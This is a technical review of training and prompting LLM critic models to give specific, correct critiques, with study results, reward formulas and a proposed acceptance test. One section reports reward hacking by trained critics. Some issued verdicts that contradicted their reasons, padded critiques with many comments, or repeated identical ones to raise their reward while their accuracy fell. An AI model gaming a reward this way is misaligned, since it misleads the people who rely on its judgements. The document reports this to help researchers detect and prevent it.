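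### People who need help finding errors

A reader who can already see what is wrong with a response loses little from a generic critique, but someone checking work that is too long or difficult to verify in full loses more. Saunders and colleagues found that people caught about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques, so critiques can help with this kind of checking. The comparison was with having no critiques, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from specific comments.

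In one exchange from the ICLR trial, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, and the system pointed out that a table in the paper seemed to give results for Llama 2-7B. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead. Generic advice to read the paper more carefully would have left the reviewer to search for the table. The system rarely made comments like this, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it.

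Critics can also notice things that experts overlook. In the Diplomacy study, three experienced players also commented on GPT-3's guesses. The F1 score for lies was 29% higher with GPT-4's feedback than with the best player's, largely because GPT-4 pointed to lies that GPT-3 had missed. In the conversation where GPT-4 correctly questioned message 0, the best player had discussed only message 6. However, Banerjee and colleagues gave the feedback only to a model, so they did not test whether it would have helped the players.

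A simple calculation shows what a vague comment could cost someone with limited time. Suppose that an answer makes 20 claims, one of which is false, and that a reader can check five. If the critique says only that "some of the details could be more precise", the reader has to choose claims at random and will find the false one 25% of the time. Now suppose that the critic names a single claim and is right 60% of the time. The reader checks that claim first and, if it turns out to be true, checks four of the other 19. The chance of finding the error is

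0.6 + 0.4 × (4/19) = 0.68.

Even a critic that named the right claim only 10% of the time would raise the chance slightly, to 29%, because the reader wastes only one check when the critic is wrong.

This advantage disappears if the reader cannot check. A reader who trusts the critic that is right 60% of the time will correct the error in 60% of cases and replace a true claim with a false one in the other 40%. If stock praise such as "clear and accurate" persuades the reader not to check anything, the chance of finding the false claim falls from 25% to zero.

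## Getting a critic to write specific and correct comments

Changing the prompt takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying before any training, though how much it helps depends on the critic. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (August 2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B revised its own answers to WritingBench, a set of writing tasks scored out of 100. Its score rose by an average of 0.97 points when it was told only to improve its answer, and by 1.01 when it was given a fixed generic critique. With critiques from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model with no special training as a critic, the gain was 1.49 points. The published prompt for writing critiques requests the most important issues and includes the instruction "Be specific and actionable." A capable critic with a plain prompt therefore added about half a point more than the generic critique did.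 With the best trained critic in the study, the total gain was 2.78 points.

### What to ask for

A prompt should ask for the exact words at fault and their location. For MultiCritique, a 2024 dataset of critiques, Lan and colleagues labelled the sentences of each response beforehand so that a critic could refer to them. Each flaw had five fields: location, description, suggested revision, relevant criterion, and severity. A program can also reject any comment whose quotation does not occur in the response. But some critics ignore requests for exact words and locations, as Llama 4 Scout did in Fichtl and colleagues' study. A comment can also quote the response accurately and still be mistaken, as when models quoted correct clinical notes and called them wrong.

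Asking for the consequence of a flaw should discourage trivial comments, because a critic that can't identify what a reader would get wrong has probably found nothing important. This argument is plausible but untested. Some evidence suggests asking for small fixes. In the August 2026 study, two critics commented on a love poem, and Qwen3-8B revised it after each critique. The smaller critic recommended tightening wordy lines and replacing stock images, and the reviser did both. The larger critic recommended varied line lengths, a seasonal arc, a quiet ending and a length of 12 to 14 lines. The revision used some of the images from that critique and grew to 17 lines. A judge had rated the larger critic's comments higher (8.67 against 7.83 out of 10) but the reviser's compliance with them much lower (3.00 against 8.25).

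The researchers picked such cases to illustrate the problem, which is milder on average. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion one lowered Qwen3-8B's compliance by 0.22 points out of 10 but raised the quality of its revisions by 0.09, or roughly 0.9 points on WritingBench's usual scale. Revising without a critique produced about the same gain. Asking the larger critic for the smallest sufficient change might have made more of its advice usable.

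Better evidence supports checking criteria one at a time and writing the reasons before the summary or verdict. Both steps were part of the procedure that made Tapwal and colleagues' small models much harder to sway with misleading labels. The procedure also required quotations, so the experiment can't show how much each step contributed. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, supplying categories of problems also made feedback on stories somewhat more specific, but it made the wording more repetitive.

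Models that reason at length before answering also tend to give better reasons. In tests by Lai and colleagues on HelpSteer3, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct verdicts that came with wrong reasons fell from 15.7% to 12.5% in thinking mode. The share was 44.8% for one version of Qwen3-4B and 34.9% for the thinking version, but the two were trained separately, so reasoning before answering is not the only difference between them. DeepSeek-V3.2 got worse, as noted earlier.

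The prompt needs to let the critic report that it found no flaw, but that alone is not enough. Rashkin and colleagues gave every model a sentence to use for undamaged stories, and GPT-3.5 used it almost at random.

### A prompt, before and after

The answer about the seasons with the July mistake can show how these requests fit together. The outputs here are invented. Suppose that the prompt is "Please evaluate this answer and give feedback", and the critic replies that the answer is good overall but some of the details could be more precise. Nothing in the prompt asked which details. A revised prompt numbers the answer's four sentences and continues:

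> Check the whole answer for factual errors, then check it again for missing steps in the explanation. For each problem, give the sentence number and the exact words, say what is wrong and what a reader would misunderstand, and suggest the smallest change that fixes it. Leave out problems that would not mislead a reader. If a check finds no problem, write "no flaw found". End with a one-sentence summary that adds nothing new.

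A usable reply would be:

> The one factual error is in sentence 4, "Australia has its summer in July". July is winter there, and a reader would think that both halves of the Earth have summer at the same time. Changing "July" to "January" would fix this. I found no flaw in the explanation.

The reviser now has a specific change to make, and a person can check the claim in seconds. The next step is to run the same prompt on the corrected answer, where both checks should find nothing. A critic under pressure to fill in the fields might instead quote "about 23 degrees" and ask for 23.4. That comment is true and has a location, a quotation and a fix, but "about 23" wouldn't mislead anyone. A worse critic might wrongly claim that the northern half leans away from the Sun in June. Both comments look better than "some of the details could be more precise", but acting on them would waste the writer's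 time or spoil the answer.

A critic that must always name a flaw writes worse comments when less is wrong, so demands for specifics need a limit on what counts as a flaw. Trivial faults can also crowd out serious ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues give the example of a critic comparing two messages to a friend who has lost a job. The critic objected that "I'm so sorry to hear" in one message might sound too somber, missed that the other brushed the friend's pain aside with "everything happens for a reason", and so preferred the worse message.

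### Rewarding right verdicts for the right reasons

Training can change what a critic does by default. Training that rewards only the outcome can make the critic's reasons vaguer, so several groups have added a reward for the reasons themselves.

Wang and colleagues, in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, multiply two rewards:

*R* = *R*(reasons) × *R*(verdict)

The verdict reward is 1 or 0, so good reasons earn nothing if the verdict is wrong, and a right verdict earns nothing if no reason matches the experts' checklist. The reward for reasons is average precision, a measure from search engines that favors putting the best results first:

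*R*(reasons) = (1/*n*) Σ *P*(*k*)

Here *n* is the number of expert points. The sum covers the positions *k* in the critic's list where a reason matches an expert point, and *P*(*k*) is the share of the first *k* reasons that match. Suppose the experts made four points and the critic's list matches two of them. If the matches come first and second, the reward is (1 + 1)/4, or 0.50. If they come third and fourth, after two irrelevant reasons, it is (1/3 + 2/4)/4, or 0.21.

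On HelpSteer3, this reward raised rationale consistency from 0.2505 to 0.3718, whereas outcome-only training had lowered it. One-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons, and 98.7% of reasons cited evidence. Verdicts also improved. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 79.1% with the combined reward and 70.0% with the verdict reward alone. But on creative writing, which the training data did not cover, rationale consistency rose only from 0.2385 to 0.2526.

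The researchers then used the critics to train another model. Its creative-writing score on Arena-Hard v2 was 41.1 before this training, 62.0 after training with the outcome-only critic and 69.1 after training with the other critic. The confidence intervals for the last two scores are well apart. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores after training were 19.1 and 21.2, in the same order, and their intervals overlap.

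R-Align, by Lai and colleagues, is stricter. The critic earns 1 if its verdict is right and a checker finds that its reasons cover the deciding factors, and 0 otherwise. On HelpSteer3, R-Align lowered spurious correctness from 40.0% to 29.2% for Qwen3-14B and from 45.8% to 34.6% for Qwen3-8B. Gemini 3 Pro, which checked the reasons, also wrote the reference critiques used in training, so part of the improvement may be that the critics explain preferences more like Gemini does.

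The models trained with these critics had better average scores, which don't depend on Gemini's checking. But the model trained with the 8B R-Align critic scored only 26.9 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, compared with 32.0 before training and 30.3 with the outcome-only critic.

RM-NLHF, from Wang, Wang and colleagues, keeps the reward for a right verdict and adds a bonus for making the same core points as a human critique. The total reward is 0 if the verdict is wrong and 1 + *λB* if it is right, where *B* is the bonus and *λ* sets its weight. *B* is 1 if the F1 score for the overlap in core points is above 0.5, and 0 if not.

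These rewards treat a vague but correct verdict very differently. Suppose again that a critic writes eight critiques of the two answers about the seasons. Three prefer the correct answer and name the July mistake, three prefer it for vague reasons, and two prefer the wrong answer. The table gives each kind of critique's advantage under the GRPO formula, with *λ* = 1. R-Align used a different algorithm, but its rewards have the same order.

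| Critique | Verdict only | Both must be right | Verdict plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, names the mistake | +0.58 | +1.29 | +1.12 |
| Right verdict, vague reasons | +0.58 | −0.77 | −0.16 |
| Wrong verdict | −1.73 | −0.77 | −1.44 |

Rewarding the critic only when its verdict and reasons are both right discourages vague critiques as strongly as wrong verdicts, which suits a critic whose reasons people will read. The bonus for good reasons discourages vagueness only slightly here, but it still rewards right verdicts more than wrong ones, so the critic can learn even when none of its eight critiques has good reasons.

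### Stretching a small supply of human critiques

Human critiques are scarce. Only about 36,000 of the roughly 164,000 comparisons in RM-NLHF's training data came with human comments. Giving the bonus only where human comments existed produced a worse critic than giving no bonus, which the researchers attribute to conflicting rewards. They therefore trained a second model to predict the reward from the question, the two responses and the critique, and used its predictions for the remaining data. They had to keep retraining this second model because a frozen copy grew less accurate as the critic's writing changed.

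The gain in verdict accuracy is about two percentage points, which is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Its ablation table gives a 7-billion-parameter critic an average of 64.8% over seven benchmarks with the bonus and 61.6% without, but the seven scores listed for the full method average 63.4%. The RM-NLHF critic's critiques also led to better revisions than an outcome-only critic's, for example 87.2% against 82.3% correct on the programming test HumanEval+. The RM-NLHF critic chose the two responses that the editor worked from in both cases, so the difference should come from the critiques. The gap was larger when the critics only picked the best of eight responses, without any revision, at 86.0% against 75.0%.

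EnGRICH, published by Li and colleagues in October 2026, keeps more of the detail in human critiques. One model learns from them to write a list of key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critic's text. If *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers of points with these labels, the bonus for a right verdict is proportional to

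2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

A false statement thus counts against the critic twice as much as an omission. For a critic that matches two of four key points, the value is 0.67 if it omits the other two and 0.50 if it gets both wrong. The critic also uses the labels when every critique in a group reaches the wrong verdict. It revises one of them after seeing the labels but not the right answer. If the new verdict is right, the revision joins the group, so the critic can learn from a comparison it would otherwise have failed completely.

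Using 12,000 human critiques and 48,000 comparisons without critiques, EnGRICH raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on seven benchmarks to 69.2%, compared with 65.9% for outcome-only training. Gemma3-12B reached 70.3% with EnGRICH and 67.4% with outcome-only training. Removing the bonus for reasons from the Gemma version raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%. When two other models used EnGRICH's critiques to revise answers, the answers improved more than they did with competing critics' critiques of about the same length.

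Li and colleagues reran the earlier methods. RM-NLHF beat outcome-only training by 0.3 percentage points with Qwen and trailed it by 0.2 with Gemma. The reward from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* did worse than outcome-only training with both models, but the comparison is unfair to that method, which needs human reasons and so trained on only a fifth of the data. RM-NLHF trained on all of it, and its mixed results suggest that the benefit of rewarding reasons depends heavily on the details.

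### How critics exploit a reward for reasons

A critic rewarded only for its reasons started giving verdicts that contradicted them, so Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for reasons by the reward for verdicts. Other failures came from how the critic's points were matched to human ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues first rewarded recall, the share of human points that the critic covered. The critic learned to write a very large number of comments, since some were bound to match, and its benchmark results fell while its reward rose. The researchers switched to F1, which penalises surplus points, but after longer training the critic began to repeat identical comments. Its critiques became extremely long, and its verdicts got worse while its reward for reasons rose. The researchers then told the checker to look for repetition first.

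The other formulas have a similar weakness. Average precision ignores reasons that come after the last match, so a critic could append any number of invented faults without lowering its score. EnGRICH's formula counts errors only on the listed key points, so a false complaint about something else doesn't affect the score. Neither study reports that its critic exploited this, and EnGRICH's critiques did not grow longer. Still, an evaluator should count unmatched comments during training and read a sample of them. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* cites a more direct defence in mathematics, where DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a second checker to penalise defects that a critic made up.

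### Rewarding the improvement a critique causes

All of these rewards compare a critique with a reference. Another approach is to let a model revise the response and reward the critic if the revision is better. MultiCritique used revisions to filter pairs of critiques for preference training. Four small models each revised a response eight times after each critique, and Lan and colleagues kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique had also led to better revisions on average. As described earlier, preference training helped with this filter but did harm without it.

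In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded critiques for how often they led to better responses. A model revises the response five times after each critique, and a judge compares each revision with the original, seeing the pair in both orders. The reward is the share of revisions the judge prefers, with ties counting half. They compared this with training on a judge's opinion of which critique was better. The table shows the same kind of share of preferred revisions on new prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

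| Critic | Before training | Trained on which critique looks better | Trained on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

Models that revised their own answers without a critic scored 72.6. Three of the five untrained critics did no better, including two built for writing critiques. Rewarding attractive critiques brought the critics to roughly this level, and only the reward for revisions took them clearly above it. The two methods also used different training algorithms, which may account for some of the gap. The models are old, so the ranking of methods matters more than the scores.

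Improvement in the revised response is a misleading reward if the critic can't tell good responses from bad. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to criticise solutions to school mathematics problems and tried several rewards. When the critic earned 1 for a correct revised answer, it became too conservative. It rarely spoiled right answers but didn't get much better at getting wrong ones corrected. When it earned 1 for a wrong answer that was corrected and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right, it became too aggressive and caused more right answers to become wrong.

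Suppose a critic thinks a solution is wrong with probability *p*. An objection leads to a wrong solution being corrected with probability *f* and a right one being made wrong with probability *s*. Under the plain reward, objecting raises the expected reward if *pf* > (1 − *p*)*s*. If *s* is twice *f*, *p* must exceed 2/3. The other reward multiplies the right side by 0.2, which lowers the threshold to 2/7, but neither reward makes the critic better at estimating *p*.

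Xi and colleagues train the critic in two stages. In the first, it is rewarded only for judging correctly whether a solution is right. In the second, it earns 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct judgement, with a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B solved 45.7% of problems alone, 53.9% with the best critic trained on revisions only, and 58.4% with this critic. This critic's judgements were 85.2% accurate, compared with 71.4% for the revision-only critic. Both stages helped in the smaller model, though omitting the first lowered the MATH score by only one percentage point. On AQuA, a multiple-choice test, critiques from a critic trained only by imitation reduced the 7B model's accuracy from 63.4% to 59.5%.

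When a task has no answer key, as with essays and stories, a generic critique can earn credit for an improvement the reviser would have made anyway. The August 2026 researchers therefore had gpt-oss-120B read the task, response, critique and revision together. It judged whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it, whether that aspect improved and whether everything stayed faithful to the task, then gave a single score. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-8B as critics, each with a different reward, and gave all their critiques to the same reviser.

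| Feedback | Gain on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Fixed generic critique | +1.01 |
| Critique of a different response, from the third trained critic | +0.55 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for critiques that look good | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| Critic rewarded for targeted improvement | +2.78 |

The reward for good-looking critiques came from a rubric that scored specificity, actionability and four similar qualities. Its gain was nearly double that of the generic text and only 0.2 points below that of the reward for better revisions. For models later trained on the revisions, it even led to a higher score than that reward on one test of creative text (49.8 to 45.1). Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone on every benchmark. Rewarding critiques that look specific is therefore a reasonable start,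 but it is better to also reward them for improving the revision.

Which critiques are useful also depends on the reviser, which changes as it learns. The researchers alternated between training the critic and the reviser for three rounds, and the reviser's own WritingBench score rose to 76.7, compared with 76.0 when they trained each once. Three annotators compared texts from the two versions for 50 prompts. The majority preferred the three-round version for 36 prompts and the one-round version for five. Critics trained for a different reviser helped less. For example, a critic trained for Llama-3.2-3B brought Qwen3-8B's score to 74.6.

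### An acceptance test

Before relying on a critic, a team can test it on the kind of work the team does. In the design proposed here, whose numbers are illustrative, the team starts with 20 tasks and five responses to each that people have checked and found sound. It copies every response and plants a different error in each copy, which gives 100 sound responses and 100 flawed ones. The critic comments on each of the 200 separately, without knowing which are flawed.

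| Question | Measure | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Does the critic notice flawed responses? | Flawed responses rejected | At least 70 of 100 |
| Does it leave sound ones alone? | Flawless responses with an invented or trivial fault | At most 4 of 100 |
| Are its reasons right? | Correct rejections that name the planted error | At least 85% |
| Are its other comments true? | Sample of 100 comments checked by hand | At least 95 |
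| Do its comments fit only their own response? | Right critique chosen from the five for the flawed answers to one task | At least 70%, where chance is 20% |
| Do revisions improve? | Gain over no feedback, generic feedback and shuffled feedback | Clearly above all three |
| Do revisions do harm? | Flawless responses made worse | At most 2 of 100 |

The critic should have to pass every line, because an average would hide the failures that matter. A critic that always writes "clear and accurate" gets a perfect score on flawless responses. If a critic always quoted the opening sentence and asked for more precision, its critiques would be easy to match to the responses. "This contains an error" earns no credit in the matching test because it fits all five candidates. The last two lines need the reviser that will receive the critiques, and a critic meant only for people can skip them. If the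 critic will supply rewards, a short training run scored by something other than the critic should replace those two lines.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, as they were for Teo and colleagues' review system, so it helps to add some real responses with known faults and report the results on those separately.

The limit of four false alarms comes from the sample size. With four in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate reaches just under 10%, while with ten it reaches 17%. Whether 4% is low enough depends on how often responses are flawed in practice. If a critic rejects 70% of flawed responses and 4% of flawless ones, and 50 of every 1,000 responses are flawed, it will raise 35 justified objections and 38 false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would leave about ten false objections, but a team would need to test the critic on about 300 flawless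 responses without a single false alarm to show that it is this reliable.
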